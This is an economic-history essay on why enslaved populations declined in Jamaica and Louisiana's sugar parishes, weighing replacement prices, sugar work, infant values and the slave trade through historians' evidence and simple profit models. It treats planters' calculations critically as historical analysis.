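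An owner who bought many captives may simply have wanted more workers than the children already on the estate could supply, so heavy buying does not show that he had compared the two costs and found buying cheaper. This would also explain why imports rose along with prices. If planters had simply been comparing costs, higher prices should have pushed them towards raising children.

### What was a baby worth?

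Tadman raises a more direct objection to the idea that planters preferred buying people to raising them. In the British West Indies, a one-year-old was priced at about 5 to 10 percent of the price of an adult man, much as in the United States. Buyers would not have paid for infants they considered a burden, so Tadman concludes that most owners would have welcomed a birth.

The prices show that a living infant was worth something, but not that it was profitable to have one. By the time a child is a year old, the planter has already lost the mother's work and paid for the first year's upkeep. In the invented example for 1751, another thirteen years of upkeep costs £38 with interest and a bought worker would cost £43, so keeping the child saves the planter about £5 by the time the child is fourteen. That saving is worth about £2.30 when the child is one, or 7 percent of the £32 price of a captive.

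So a one-year-old could sell for a price within Tadman's range even though the full cost of raising a worker, £59, was well above the cost of buying one. An owner in this position would want to keep a baby already born but would have no financial reason to take a woman out of the cane field so that she could have another.

The similar proportion in the United States also fits this reading. Infants could be worth a tenth of an adult whether or not owners could buy captives from ships, so the proportion is weak evidence of which source of workers was cheaper. The amount of money is more informative. A tenth of £32 is about £3 and a tenth of £72 is about £7, so owners had more financial reason to keep infants alive as captives became more expensive.

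### Hostility or indifference

The sociologist Orlando Patterson argued that Jamaican planters were hostile to births, often punishing women for becoming pregnant and discouraging them from spending time on their children. He also thought that slavery so demoralised the enslaved that they lost interest in having families.

Tadman finds little evidence for either claim. He points out that Patterson's account of the enslaved comes largely from slaveowners, who routinely described them as careless parents. The owners had a motive to blame the mothers, since this spared them from explaining why so few children survived on their estates.

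Indifference to births fits the evidence better than hostility does. Indifferent owners would have accepted any children who came but refused to give up much work or food for them, while hostile owners should have tried to prevent even births that cost them nothing. Infant prices were above zero, and Higman found that women on sugar estates got only some concessions for pregnancy and nursing. Indifference also fits Morgan's view that poor food and harsh work were the main causes of the low birth rate. Some owners may still have punished pregnant women, as Patterson says, but his explanation requires this to have been common.

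The difference may have been slight for the women. A manager who wanted children but kept pregnant women digging cane holes could have had as few births on his estate as one who wanted none.

If captives became expensive, a hostile owner would go on discouraging births, but an indifferent one would start to encourage them once a child was worth more than the work its mother missed. In 1788, when prices were well above their level in Newton's time, Jamaica began paying overseers twenty shillings for every child they raised to twelve months. The Assembly evidently thought that overseers would do more to keep babies alive if they were paid for it, which makes sense if most of them had been indifferent.

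## How does the price of a replacement affect how hard an owner works someone?

The naturalist Alexander von Humboldt, who visited Cuba at the start of the nineteenth century, heard people there "coolly" discuss whether to spare enslaved people or use them up, the same choice that Newton's planter had described in Antigua. Humboldt writes that on some Cuban plantations, 15 to 18 percent of the enslaved people died every year.

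Neither Newton nor Humboldt recorded the figures behind these calculations. A simple model shows which figures an owner would need and how his answer would change with the price of a replacement.

### The work-rate rule

Suppose an owner wants to keep one field post filled permanently, and buys a new worker as soon as the last one dies. He chooses a work rate, e, which covers both the length of the day and the pace. Four other quantities matter:

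- y(e) is the value of what the worker produces in a year at that work rate.
- u is the yearly cost of the worker's upkeep.
- m(e) is the chance that the worker dies during the year.
- P is the replacement cost, including the risk of losing the newcomer in seasoning.

If 5 percent of workers die each year and a replacement costs £40, deaths cost the owner an average of £2 a year for each post. In general they cost m(e)P, so his average yearly profit is:

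y(e) − u − m(e)P

Harder work raises output, but it also raises the death rate. The owner gains by raising the work rate as long as the extra output is worth more than the extra deaths cost him. His profit is highest where the two are equal:

y′(e) = m′(e)P

Here y′(e) is the extra output from working someone slightly harder, and m′(e) is the extra chance of death. Upkeep drops out if it is the same at every work rate.

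Under this rule, the owner counts a worker's death only as the price of a replacement, P, and ignores the worker's own interest in staying alive. Hornbeck and Logan (2025), in *One Giant Leap*, calculate an average market price of about $430 for an enslaved person in 1860. They value that person's life at about $6,000, based on how much extra pay people require to take dangerous jobs. By these estimates, an American owner who counted only the market price would have counted about 7 percent of the loss.

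### A worked example

In this invented example, an estate owner can work people moderately or drive them harder. With moderate work, each worker brings in £15 a year after upkeep, and 2 percent die each year. With harder work, each brings in £18, and 7 percent die.

| | Moderate | Driven |
|---|---|---|
| Output less upkeep | £15.00 | £18.00 |
| Workers who die each year | 2% | 7% |
| Profit if a replacement costs £40 | £14.20 | £15.20 |
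| Profit if a replacement costs £60 | £13.80 | £13.80 |
| Profit if a replacement costs £100 | £13.00 | £11.00 |

Working people harder brings in £3 more per worker each year and kills an extra 5 in 100. The owner breaks even when a replacement costs £60 (£3 divided by 0.05), so working people this hard is profitable only if a replacement costs less than that.

Whatever the exact numbers, a higher replacement price never gives a profit-seeking owner a reason to choose a deadlier regime if nothing else changes. A deadlier regime would increase his profit only if the extra output were worth more than the cost of replacing the additional workers who died. If that were true at the high price, the regime would have been even more profitable at the low price, and he would already have been using it.

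In *Notas sobre a demografia das populações escravas da América*, Martins compares using up workers with using up land. European farmers were short of land, so they manured it and let it lie fallow. In the Americas land was cheap, and it was often more profitable to exhaust a field and move on to another.

How much the price matters is harder to say. An owner could usually choose something between the two regimes, as in this version of the example:

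| Hours a day | Output less upkeep | Workers who die each year | Break-even price for the last hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | £15.00 | 2% | |
| 11 | £16.50 | 3% | £150 |
| 12 | £17.50 | 4.5% | £67 |
| 13 | £18.00 | 7% | £20 |

Each extra hour of work adds less output and kills more people than the one before. An owner who pays £40 for a replacement works people twelve hours a day, and one who pays £100 works them eleven. The price is two and a half times as high, but the death rate falls only from 4.5 to 3 percent.

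By the earlier estimate, about 13 more seasoned adults died each year per 1,000 people in Jamaica than in the United States in the last quarter of the eighteenth century. If driving caused all those extra deaths, replacing the dead would have cost about 11 shillings a year for each person on the estate when a bought worker cost £43, including seasoning, and about 25 shillings when the cost was £96. The rise in price alone would have given an owner a reason to ease off only if driving brought in between 11 and 25 shillings' worth of extra sugar per person. Below that range driving didn't pay even at the lower price, and above it driving still paid at the higher one.

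Estate lists cannot show which case was typical, because they record how many people died but not how much less sugar the same people would have made under an easier regime.

### Deaths that come years later

So far we have assumed that the extra deaths happen in the same year as the extra work. The interest rate then makes no difference, because the owner receives the extra output and pays to replace the dead at the same time. But overwork can also weaken people who die of it much later.

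Suppose the extra deaths come ten years after the work that caused them, and the owner can earn 10 percent a year on his money. A £100 replacement costs him the equivalent of £39 today, because £39 invested now would grow to £100 in ten years. That is below the break-even price of £60, so driving is again more profitable. A replacement would have to cost more than £156 for the moderate regime to earn him more. At 5 percent interest, the £100 replacement would cost the equivalent of £61 today, and the moderate regime would be very slightly more profitable.

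An owner in this position might not change even if he could see that a gentler neighbour was making more money. After many years of driving people hard, he earns £11 a year from each post while the neighbour earns £13. If he switches, his output falls immediately, but people go on dying from the earlier work for ten years. He would earn £8 a year for that decade and £13 a year afterwards. At 10 percent interest, the later gain of £2 a year is worth less than the £3 a year he would first give up.

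Debt has the same effect as a high interest rate. A planter who thinks he has a one in twenty chance each year of losing his estate to creditors will discount future costs at roughly 15 percent instead of 10, and will then count the £100 replacement as only about £25.

Overwork also disables people, which can cost an owner more than a death. Feeding a worn-out worker for ten years at £2 a year adds about £12, discounted at 10 percent a year, to the price of a replacement. Newton's planter spoke of wearing people out "before they became useless", which would have saved that expense.

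A resale market could make owners bear the loss from overworking someone sooner. If buyers can see that a person is worn out, the price falls at once, even if that person would live another ten years. *Life in the Gulag* (Anderson and Tollison, 1985), an article mainly about Soviet labour camps, argues that this protected enslaved people in the American South. Prices there reflected health, strength and skill, and about one slaveholder in twenty-two sold someone in a given year. The article suggests that where Caribbean owners worked people to death, it was mostly because the slave market worked badly.

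They offer no Caribbean evidence for this, and a resale market would protect workers less than they claim. It makes an owner pay only for damage that buyers notice, and sellers have good reason to hide damage. Like any appeal to an owner's self-interest, it also protects a worker only up to the cost of a replacement.

### Prices and output rise together

The model treats P as given, but what buyers will pay for a worker depends on what the worker produces. How closely price follows output depends on whether new captives are still arriving.

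Where owners cannot import people, they compete for those already there and bid the price up to the profit they expect from each one. Econlib, an online economics library, puts the average return on enslaved people in the American South at 8 to 10 percent, about the same as on other American investments. Southern buyers therefore seem to have paid roughly what a person's future work was worth to them. Where imports continue, the price can stay well below the expected profit. *Slavery and Supervision in Comparative Perspective* (Fenoaltea, 1984) points out that slavery could then survive as long as what a slave would produce for the owner was worth at least the price of an import.

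In the worked example, a worker under the moderate regime earns the owner £15 a year and has a 2 percent chance of dying each year. At 10 percent interest, that income is worth £15 ÷ (0.10 + 0.02), or £125. If owners could not import anyone, they would bid the price up to about £125, and at that price driving workers harder would lose money. If ships delivered equally productive workers for £40, driving them harder would be profitable.

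Suppose the price of sugar doubles. Driving people then brings in an extra £6 a year instead of £3, so the break-even price rises from £60 to £120. If ships still deliver replacements at £100, an owner who had no reason to drive people before the boom now has one. Without imports, the price of a worker would rise to at least £250, and driving would still lose money. A boom could therefore make owners harsher in a colony with an open slave trade but not in one without.

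What matters is therefore the price relative to the extra output from harder work. The price of a captive from the ships more than doubled between 1750 and 1807, but output per worker was also rising, so the higher price protected enslaved people less than it would have if output had stayed the same. A high price also does not prove that imports had stopped. Anderson and Tollison cite research showing that prices rose markedly in Cuba through the 1850s, when ships were still landing captives there.

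### Mothers and infants

A woman's death costs her owner any children she would have had, and harder work can reduce births even if she survives. If b(e) is the number of children a woman bears in a year and V is what a newborn is worth to the owner after all expenses, his profit becomes:

y(e) − u − m(e)P + b(e)V

If driving a woman cuts her births from one every five years to one every ten, and V is £10, the owner loses £1 a year in births. His gain from driving her is therefore £2 instead of £3, and her break-even price falls from £60 to £40. At a replacement cost of £50, he would make more money by driving men but not women. If a newborn is worth nothing to him, he has no such reason to treat men and women differently.

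High interest rates keep V low because a child's work is years away. Martins shows this with figures for field hands in the older southern states around 1850. A child cost $25 a year until the age of four and began to cover their upkeep at nine. With no interest, the child's work had repaid the expense by age fifteen. At 10 percent interest, repayment took until twenty or twenty-one, even without counting the mother's lost work.

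Martins quotes Fogel and Engerman's argument that owners encouraged births only where enslaved people could expect to live past the age at which their work had repaid the cost of raising them. Life expectancy at birth was more than five years above that age in the United States and more than five years below it in Jamaica. This is a rough test, because infant deaths lower life expectancy a great deal but cost an owner relatively little.

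The low value of infants helps explain why nearly half of enslaved children in the United States died before fifteen, even though replacements were expensive there. Barzel (1977), in *An Economic Analysis of Slavery*, cites Fogel and Engerman's finding that enslaved women in the South were less likely than white women to die in childbirth, but their babies were more likely to die than white babies. He points out that a woman of childbearing age sold for about $400 to $500, and an infant for about a tenth of that. An owner interested only in money would have spent up to $500 to save the mother, but only about $50 to save the child.

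Barzel infers this from prices and does not show what owners spent. If he is right, though, the deaths of so many American children are much weaker evidence against the replacement-cost argument than they seem, because high prices for adults could have led owners to protect adults without doing much for babies.

### When the manager does not pay for the dead

On an estate with an absent owner, the person who sets the pace of work may not pay for replacements. In the example, a manager who receives 5 percent of the value of the crop earns an extra three shillings a year for each worker he drives. A death costs him nothing, whether a replacement costs the owner £40 or £100, so he has a reason to keep driving people until harder work no longer adds to the crop.

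The owner could correct this by charging the manager 5 percent of the cost of each replacement. But the owner would have to know which deaths to blame on the manager, and a manager who expected to leave within a few years would escape the charge for later deaths. Jamaica's payment to overseers for each child who survived a year was a crude attempt at a similar correction.

This complicates any comparison between Jamaica and the United States. Southern owners mostly ran their own plantations, so they would have responded more to the price of a replacement than overseers in Jamaica did. Even if replacements had cost the same in both places, the model would predict that enslaved people were worked harder in Jamaica.

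### Food, force and rewards

Economists have published several models of how a profit-seeking owner would treat enslaved workers, but the best known are mainly about work, food and punishment, and have little to do with deaths.

Barzel compares an enslaved worker with a free one of equal ability. The free worker stops when another hour's pay is worth less to him than the rest he would lose. An owner gains nothing from the enslaved worker's leisure, so he has reason to demand longer hours or a faster pace until the extra output just covers the extra food the work requires. The enslaved worker therefore works harder than the free one, even if the work never kills anybody.

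Barzel argues that the same pursuit of profit leads the owner to provide enough food, since starving a worker would be like depriving a truck of gasoline. He cites Fogel and Engerman's findings that southern slave farms were 28 percent more efficient than free ones and that enslaved people's diet had at least 10 percent more calories than free people's. Other economists have disputed both findings, and Steckel's measurements suggest that owners fed children badly. Even an adequate diet would not show that owners were kind, since hard work requires more food.

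Barzel's basic model has no death rate, so the owner buys food only for the work it makes possible. But some food mainly helps people live longer. An owner who can replace people cheaply has less reason to pay for that food, and could give them enough to get through the harvest but not enough to stay healthy for twenty years. That would explain how Newton's planter could recommend both the hardest possible work and poor food.

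Barzel also offers a reason why owners might work some people to death even when replacements were expensive. An owner could not easily tell how much each person was able to do. If he based each person's daily task on how much they seemed able to do, everyone would have a reason to appear weak. A uniform task removed that reason, but the weakest workers might die of exhaustion trying to finish it. Barzel admits that some of his evidence consists of cases he found to fit his theory rather than tests, chosen in advance, that could have refuted it.

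*Optimal food allocation in a slave economy* (Rees, Komlos and Long, 2003) models how an owner would divide food over a person's life. Food in childhood and adolescence affects how much work that person can do as an adult, so the owner has to weigh the cost of food now against the value of a stronger worker later. At 10 percent interest, £1 spent on food must bring in about £2.60 to be worthwhile if the return comes ten years later. This could help explain Steckel's finding that enslaved children were very short and caught up after they joined the adult workforce, when extra food brought an immediate return.

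Force and rewards are the subject of Canarella and Tomaske (1975), in *The Optimal Utilization of Slaves*. In their model, the total labour an owner gets is:

L = G(F, B) × S

S is the number of enslaved people, F is the force the owner uses, and B is the rewards he gives them, which Canarella and Tomaske call bribes. G is the labour each person does under a given mixture of force and rewards. The owner chooses the most profitable mixture while S stays fixed, so nobody in the model dies from the force.

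If force did kill people, its cost would include m(F)P, the cost of replacing them. An owner would then have reason to use more force and fewer rewards when replacements were cheap, and to rely more on rewards when they were expensive, even if he cared nothing for the workers.

Canarella and Tomaske left this out deliberately. In a note, they write that there is no evidence that southern owners systematically starved slaves or worked them to death. They add that a model should allow for these practices where slaves were cheap because their captors had taken them in war or political oppression. That condition fits Jamaica before 1807 much better than the South after 1808.

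## Was the cause cheap replacement or sugar?

Jamaica and the American South differed in their crops as well as in the price of a replacement worker. Most enslaved people in Jamaica worked on sugar estates, while southern planters mainly grew tobacco, rice and cotton. If sugar work killed people whatever their price, the low price of captives might explain little of the contrast in mortality. Southern Louisiana provides a test, because planters there grew sugar after 1808 with workers they had to buy from other American owners.

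### Work on a sugar estate

The heaviest job on a British Caribbean estate was cane holing, or digging pits for new cane. Radburn and Roberts's *Gold versus Life* describes how workers marked out a grid of squares about three feet across and dug a hole about six inches deep in each. The banks around the holes held in manure and kept soil from washing away. Workers dug in step with one another, using heavy iron hoes, and a driver beat anyone who fell behind. One Jamaican planter expected each person to dig a hundred holes a day, which Radburn and Roberts calculate meant moving eleven tons of soil. Another planter, Bryan Edwards, put the norm at sixty to eighty holes, or about seven to nine tons, except in loose soil.

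Holing lasted from May to November, the hottest and wettest part of the year. Sickness and deaths on sugar estates peaked between October and January. In a sample of 391 deaths from 1779 to 1798, women were three times as likely to die in October as in May. Rain also brought mosquitoes and fevers, but free whites on the islands do not seem to have died more often in those months. This suggests that the work caused the extra deaths, though some of the dead may have caught fevers that better-fed and better-rested people survived.

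At harvest the danger was lack of sleep. Gangs kept the mill and boiling house running day and night to process the cane before it spoiled. In Louisiana they also had to finish before severe frosts ruined the standing cane. Witnesses told the U.S. Treasury in the mid-1840s that the boiling season required about seventy days of eighteen hours each. A steam engine and mill cost at least $6,000, so a planter who let them stand idle lost money on the machinery as well as the crop. A cotton planter had no such deadline, because picked cotton could wait in a shed until a neighbour had labour or equipment to lend.

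Sugar planters wanted strong adults for this work, especially men. But in Jamaica, women did most of the holing because the skilled jobs went to men.

### Tadman's test in Louisiana

Commercial sugar planting began in Louisiana in the 1790s and never employed more than about 6 percent of the enslaved people in the United States. Thirteen parishes (counties) grew most of the crop. Their enslaved population rose from about 20,000 in 1820 to 87,340 in 1860.

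Tadman chose these parishes because several of the usual explanations for Caribbean deaths do not apply there. Planters bought people from Virginia, Maryland, the Carolinas and other slaveholding states, so almost none of the newcomers had just arrived from Africa. The population was also counted in a census every ten years, unlike that of eighteenth-century Jamaica. But as in the Caribbean trade, about two thirds of the people these sugar planters bought were male. Buyers in the rest of the South, including the cotton parishes of Louisiana, bought roughly equal numbers of males and females.

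The census gives the population at each date but not the number of people traders brought in, so Tadman had to estimate that number. For the 1840s he started with the lists that captains in the coastal trade had to file. The surviving lists for New Orleans name 18,647 people. He checked a sample against a separate record of shipments from Baltimore, published by Harriet Beecher Stowe, and found that about a third of the lists were missing. Allowing for the missing lists, he estimated a total of 27,831.

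Many of these people went to cotton planters. Tadman used the sex ratio to estimate how many went to sugar planters, who bought a higher proportion of males. Males made up 58.4 percent of the people on the lists, compared with about 67.5 percent of those bought for sugar and 50 percent of those bought for anything else. These proportions imply that 48 percent went to sugar planters. He assigned four fifths of that group to the thirteen parishes, then added people who came by way of Mobile, overland or down the Mississippi River.

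| | 1840s | 1850s |
|---|---|---|
| Enslaved population at the start | 51,792 | 73,829 |
| Estimated arrivals | 26,783 | 26,970 |
| Start plus arrivals | 78,575 | 100,799 |
| Enslaved population at the end | 73,829 | 87,340 |
| Natural change in the sugar parishes | −6% | −13% |
| Natural change among all US enslaved people | +27.8% | +23.4% |

The loss on Louisiana's sugar plantations in the 1850s works out at about 17 per 1,000 people a year, close to Jamaica's loss of about 20 per 1,000 a year between 1775 and 1800. Seasoning may have caused more than half of Jamaica's loss, but Louisiana's workforce had never crossed the Atlantic.

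Tadman then calculated how much of the gap between the sugar parishes and the rest of the country came from deaths and how much from missing children. He applied the survival rates of the whole southern enslaved population to the people living in the parishes in 1850 and those who arrived during the decade. At those rates, 82,440 people aged ten or over should have been there in 1860, but the census recorded 67,520, which is 14,920 fewer. The total shortfall, compared with a population growing at the national rate, was 33,890. Excess deaths among people aged ten or over therefore made up 44 percent of the gap, and missing children the other 56 percent.

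He attributes about two fifths of the shortage of children to the shortage of women, and the rest to women having fewer children and more of those children dying. Too few women accounts for about 22 percent of the whole gap, and too few surviving children per woman for about 34 percent.

### How uncertain are the import estimates?

Some steps in this calculation are little more than informed guesses. Tadman assumes, without a direct count, that half as many people reached the sugar parishes overland as by sea. For the late 1850s he relies heavily on a slave trader, Philip Thomas, who wrote in December 1859 that about 3,000 people were for sale in New Orleans. From this figure, Tadman estimates that traders sold 7,500 people there that season and that about 3,300 of them went to the thirteen parishes.

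An error in these figures matters more for the 1840s than for the 1850s. If arrivals in the 1840s were 18 percent lower than Tadman estimates, births equalled deaths. For the 1850s, they would have to be only half his estimate. Tadman believes he has undercounted the overland trade in the 1840s, and that the true natural decrease was probably at least 13 percent in both decades. In 1844 a New Orleans merchant with links to the sugar trade put the loss at about 1 percent a year, which falls between Tadman's two figures.

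He also makes no allowance for people who left the thirteen parishes. Sugar was spreading beyond them in the 1850s, and anyone whose owner moved them to a newer estate there would count as a death in these figures.

Whatever the true number of arrivals, the sugar parishes did worse than the country as a whole. Their enslaved population grew by 18.3 percent in the 1850s, even though the planters were buying people by the thousand. The country's enslaved population grew by 23.4 percent through births alone.

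The split between adults and children is less certain than the loss itself. If a quarter fewer people arrived in the 1850s than Tadman thinks, the adult share of the gap falls from 44 to 35 percent. His figures for the 1840s give about 30 percent, although he suspects this is too low because of the undercount of arrivals.

With Tadman's own figures, excess deaths in Louisiana among people aged ten and over come to about 18 a year for every 1,000 inhabitants. With a quarter fewer arrivals, they would still come to about 12. The earlier estimate for Jamaica in the last quarter of the eighteenth century, leaving out seasoning, was about 13. The two places are not strictly comparable, since the Jamaican figure covers coffee farms and towns as well as sugar estates. But if high prices had protected adults in Louisiana as much as the replacement-cost argument suggests, the Louisiana figure should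 have been far lower.

### Fevers, breastfeeding, food and the shortage of women

Disease alone probably does not explain the deaths on southern Louisiana's sugar plantations, although the region was unhealthy. Yellow fever and cholera were feared in New Orleans but killed few people on the plantations. Malaria was a more serious threat. Most of the sugar parishes had a high risk of malaria, but so did some cotton parishes in the west of the state. In 1860 those cotton parishes had 1,226 enslaved children under ten for every 1,000 enslaved women of childbearing age, compared with 922 in the sugar parishes and 1,320 in the South as a whole. The rice district of South Carolina had worse malaria than either group of parishes, yet its enslaved population grew slowly by natural increase.

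This is good evidence that malaria did not cause the shortage of children. It is weaker evidence about adult deaths, because a ratio of children to women does not measure how many adults died. We also cannot use Louisiana to judge how much disease contributed to the Caribbean losses, since people moved there from Virginia did not face the same change of diseases as people brought from Africa to Jamaica.

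Fogel and Engerman attribute the low Caribbean birth rate to long breastfeeding, as was customary in Africa. This explanation fits Louisiana's sugar parishes poorly. The birth rate was low there too, although the women came from the same American-born population as women on cotton plantations, who had far more surviving children. Fogel and Engerman inferred long breastfeeding from the wide age gaps between surviving children in the Caribbean, but Tadman points out that stillbirths, infant deaths, poor health and the death of a husband would produce the same gaps. African customs may still have lowered births somewhat in Jamaica.

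Diet is harder to separate from work. Fogel argued that enslaved Americans were tall and therefore well fed, and that good food helped their numbers grow. Tadman doubts the height records, and also replies that what matters is the food left over after the body has met the demands of work. A ration that kept a cotton hand healthy could leave a cane cutter starving, so the Louisiana case doesn't show how much of the blame belongs to poor food and how much to hard work.

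Follett's *Heat, sex, and sugar* found that conceptions among enslaved women on Louisiana's large sugar estates peaked during the harvest, when hours were longest, and collapsed during the rest of the year. Long hours alone would have produced the opposite pattern. Follett attributes the seasonal pattern to a combination of overwork, heat, exhaustion, poor nutrition, hormones and breastfeeding.

On Tadman's figures, the shortage of women explains about a fifth of Louisiana's gap and none of the adult deaths. It explains even less in late eighteenth-century Jamaica, where the numbers of men and women were closer to equal but births were still low.

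Buying people could lower births in another way, whatever crop they grew. Women sold to another state often had to leave their children behind and needed time to find a new partner. Together, the states that bought more people than they sold had 1,104 children for every 1,000 women. That is more than half of the way down from the southern average of 1,320 to the sugar parishes' 922. By comparing the sugar parishes with the whole South, Tadman therefore attributes to sugar some losses that came from the slave trade within the United States.

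### Different crops, similar prices

Louisiana shows that sugar workers could die in large numbers even when they were expensive. Comparing people who cost about the same but worked on different crops isolates the effect of sugar more directly.

*Experience of Slavery, Transition to Freedom* (Beigelman 2026) does this for Guadeloupe and Martinique, two French islands where sugar grew in nearly every parish but took up much more of the land in some than in others. Between 1837 and 1847, the parishes with the most sugar had more deaths per birth, and more of their dead were of working age. Soil and slopes differed little between these parishes and the others. In notarial records from late eighteenth-century Martinique, people on sugar plantations were valued at an average of 1,537 francs, and people on other plantations at 1,545 francs. Women were 51 percent of both groups.

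Prices and sex ratios were so similar that neither can easily explain the extra deaths. However, the valuations predate the death records by about fifty years. Sugar plantations were also larger, averaging eighty enslaved workers in 1820 compared with fifteen on coffee plantations, so crowding and harsher discipline may account for some of the extra deaths.

Beigelman also cites death rates that Higman calculated for the British West Indies, 50 per 1,000 on sugar plantations and 30 on coffee plantations. Both are above Tulloch's average of 28 for the whole region, so the two men must have measured different things or used different methods. The ratio between the sugar and coffee rates is probably more reliable than either rate. *Unravelling Mortality in Enslavement* also reports higher death rates on sugar plantations than on coffee or cotton plantations in Suriname.

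Records from a single estate can better isolate the effect of field work, because everyone on it had the same owner and lived in the same place. Managers put the strongest people in the cane fields and took them out when their health failed, so a simple comparison makes field work look safer than it was. Forster and Smith (2011), in *Surviving slavery*, applied a statistical method designed to correct for this to the lists from the Mesopotamia estate. The strongest evidence that the work itself shortened lives is their estimate that someone who worked continuously in the cane-field gangs survived for about 30 percent less time than someone who never did.

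The same estate does not fit the replacement-cost argument well. According to Brasenose College's *Research Sketch*, the younger Joseph Foster Barham was appalled by the slave trade and stopped buying new arrivals from Africa in 1792. This cut off his cheapest source of workers, so his managers sent more of the women he already owned into the cane fields, where the work was deadliest. An earlier version of *Surviving Slavery* found that women who first appeared on the lists under his ownership had a higher risk of death than women first listed under his father, but found no such increase among men.

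### Slavery without sugar

If sugar was the main cause, enslaved populations elsewhere in the Americas should have grown where people did other work. The most useful example is Minas Gerais, an inland region of Brazil. In the nineteenth century, slaveholders there ran farms and businesses that mostly supplied customers within Brazil, and the enslaved population grew by natural increase. Ships kept landing captives in Brazil until about 1850, so at least some of this growth probably happened while slaveholders could still buy Africans. Access to the slave trade evidently did not by itself make deaths exceed births.

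*Unravelling Mortality in Enslavement* adds the Brazilian provinces of Paraná and Piauí and fuller figures for Curaçao. Between 1840 and 1862, Curaçao's enslaved population had about 35 births and 20 deaths per 1,000 people a year. Most estates there raised cattle and grew food for the island, and owners usually lived on them or visited often. But Curaçao had neither a sugar industry nor a supply of new captives in those years, so its figures cannot show whether sugar or cheap replacement mattered more.

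Mining, like sugar, produced natural decrease, and coffee had the worst record of the plantation crops after sugar. But most of the Africans who survived the crossing, perhaps 60 to 70 percent, went to sugar plantations, so sugar had by far the largest effect on the total.

### Why high prices did not protect Louisiana's workers

Tadman calls his explanation monocausal, meaning that only sugar is sufficient to explain the contrast across the Americas. But he also writes that long-run natural decrease required sugar, slavery and access to a slave trade. Jamaica's Black population began to grow by natural increase around 1840, after slavery ended, while the island still produced sugar. The Black population of Barbados, another sugar island, had begun to do so earlier, during slavery but after the slave trade from Africa had closed.

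Tadman argues that access to a slave trade mattered mainly because it let planters keep a workforce with far more men than women. By his own figures, that imbalance explains only about a fifth of the gap in Louisiana. More basically, a supply of people to buy let planters keep losing workers every year without running out of them. Louisiana planters paid high American prices and still worked people to death, which supports Cairnes, who thought such a supply was enough, over Mill, who thought it also had to be cheap.

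The high price did not protect workers, partly because sugar planters were a small part of the market. Cotton planters made up most of the buyers in the South, and what they could earn from a worker largely set the price. A sugar planter could buy workers from Virginia at that price, almost as if from an outside supply, and then get more out of each extra hour of work than a cotton planter could, especially in the weeks before the frost.

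Tadman's figures for the 1850s imply a little over two extra deaths a year for every hundred people aged ten or over. If a replacement cost $1,000, those deaths cost the planter about $24 a year for each worker. Suppose, using invented values, that driving people hard enough to cause those deaths produced an extra $15 worth of cotton or $40 worth of sugar per worker each year. The cotton planter would lose money and the sugar planter would gain, so a $1,000 replacement could cost more than the break-even price on a cotton plantation and less on a sugar plantation.

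Sugar raised what an owner gained by driving people, and cheap captives lowered what he lost when they died, so they could both be causes. Jamaica before 1807 had both, while Louisiana had sugar without cheap captives and still lost people at close to the Jamaican rate. This suggests that sugar explains more of the contrast between the Caribbean and the South than price does, but it doesn't show how many people would have died in Louisiana if planters there could have bought captives at Jamaican prices.

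Historians since Tadman generally accept that sugar was exceptionally deadly, but not that it was the only cause. Follett confirms that the enslaved population of Louisiana's sugar region declined, and gives half a dozen reasons. Morgan blames disease and poor food as well as the demands of the work. *Unravelling Mortality in Enslavement* concludes that several connected causes probably determined how each population fared, and cites Barbados as an example of natural increase on a sugar island.

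### Hiring other people's workers

Caribbean planters sometimes responded to higher prices for captives by hiring jobbing gangs instead of making the work less deadly. These gangs, available from the early eighteenth century, were groups of enslaved people whose owners rented them out for heavy work, especially cane holing. Radburn and Roberts find that planters used them more as the price of captives rose. Mesopotamia's managers spent about £100 a year on them between 1751 and 1777, and £293 a year between 1798 and 1808. In 1783 the manager of Parham, a large estate in Antigua, explained that losing one good worker would cost much more than paying a gang to hole many acres.

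That is the replacement-cost argument in a planter's own accounts. Hiring jobbing gangs did spare some people on the estates, but the people in the gangs had to dig the holes instead. Jobbers, who owned the gangs, were often overseers or doctors trying to make enough money to become planters themselves. They bought many of their workers straight from the ships and sometimes put them to heavy labour within weeks. One Jamaican jobber, William Fitzmaurice, told Parliament that he had bought ninety-five people and, four years later, sold fifty-two. Radburn and Roberts count the other forty-three as losses. Another jobber, James Blaw, lost more than twenty people in six or seven years while building up a gang of forty-nine.

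Jobbers paid the same rising prices for captives as planters did. They could afford to replace workers who died because holing paid about twice as much as hiring out the same number of people individually. One planter estimated that a jobber earned back the cost of his workers in three or four years. An early nineteenth-century writer observed that when sugar prices were high, jobbers could charge more and were tempted to drive their gangs harder, even at the risk of killing them.

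Radburn and Roberts estimate that about one in ten enslaved people in the British Caribbean worked in a jobbing gang in the last quarter of the eighteenth century. When one of these workers died after digging cane holes at Mesopotamia, the death did not appear on the estate's lists, because the Barhams did not own that person. The lists therefore omit some of the deaths that the estate's sugar caused, and probably omit more in the years when captives cost the most.

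## Did closing the slave trade keep more people alive?

The 1808 ban on importing slaves cannot have started the natural growth of the enslaved population in the United States. Births among enslaved people exceeded deaths by about 1710 in Maryland and Virginia, and somewhat later in South Carolina. Slave ships kept arriving in all three colonies for decades after that.

### What changed in the United States after 1808

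The ban did change where planters bought people. Drescher estimates in *The Fragmentation of Atlantic Slavery and the British Intercolonial Slave Trade* that the United States took in about 17,900 captives a year in 1804 and 1805. Between 1808 and 1833, the states where slavery was expanding received about 16,200 people a year from the older slave states, so sales and forced moves within the country had nearly replaced the trade from Africa. In the early 1830s a field hand cost 1.8 times as much in New Orleans as in Richmond, so an owner in Virginia could profit from a birth by selling the child south years later.

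Owners in the older states therefore had a stronger interest in births, but the enslaved population's growth slowed from 31 percent in the 1820s to 23.4 percent in the 1850s, when prices were close to their peak. The slowdown may reflect fewer births rather than more deaths, so it does not show that people were dying younger.

The ban was only one reason that slave prices rose. Demand for cotton made each worker's output more valuable, and prices rose even in Cuba and Brazil, where imports continued.

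### Sugar without slave ships

The British colonies are a better test, because planters there went on growing sugar after 1807 but could no longer buy people from Africa. They could not easily buy from other colonies either. According to Drescher, the government required a licence to move anyone between colonies. Until 1818, the newest colonies could bring in at most 3 percent of their existing enslaved population each year. From then on, owners who moved people had to keep families together. Trinidad and Demerara, a mainland colony that later became part of British Guiana, together received about 800 people a year from 1808 to 1833. Over the same period, Cuba took in 12,300 a year and Brazil 34,800.

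British planters had less than a year between the Act and the last legal landings. Denmark, which had its own Caribbean sugar islands, gave its planters ten years' notice in an ordinance of 1792. A delay that long lets planters buy extra captives before the deadline, so seasoning deaths can rise before the ban ends them.

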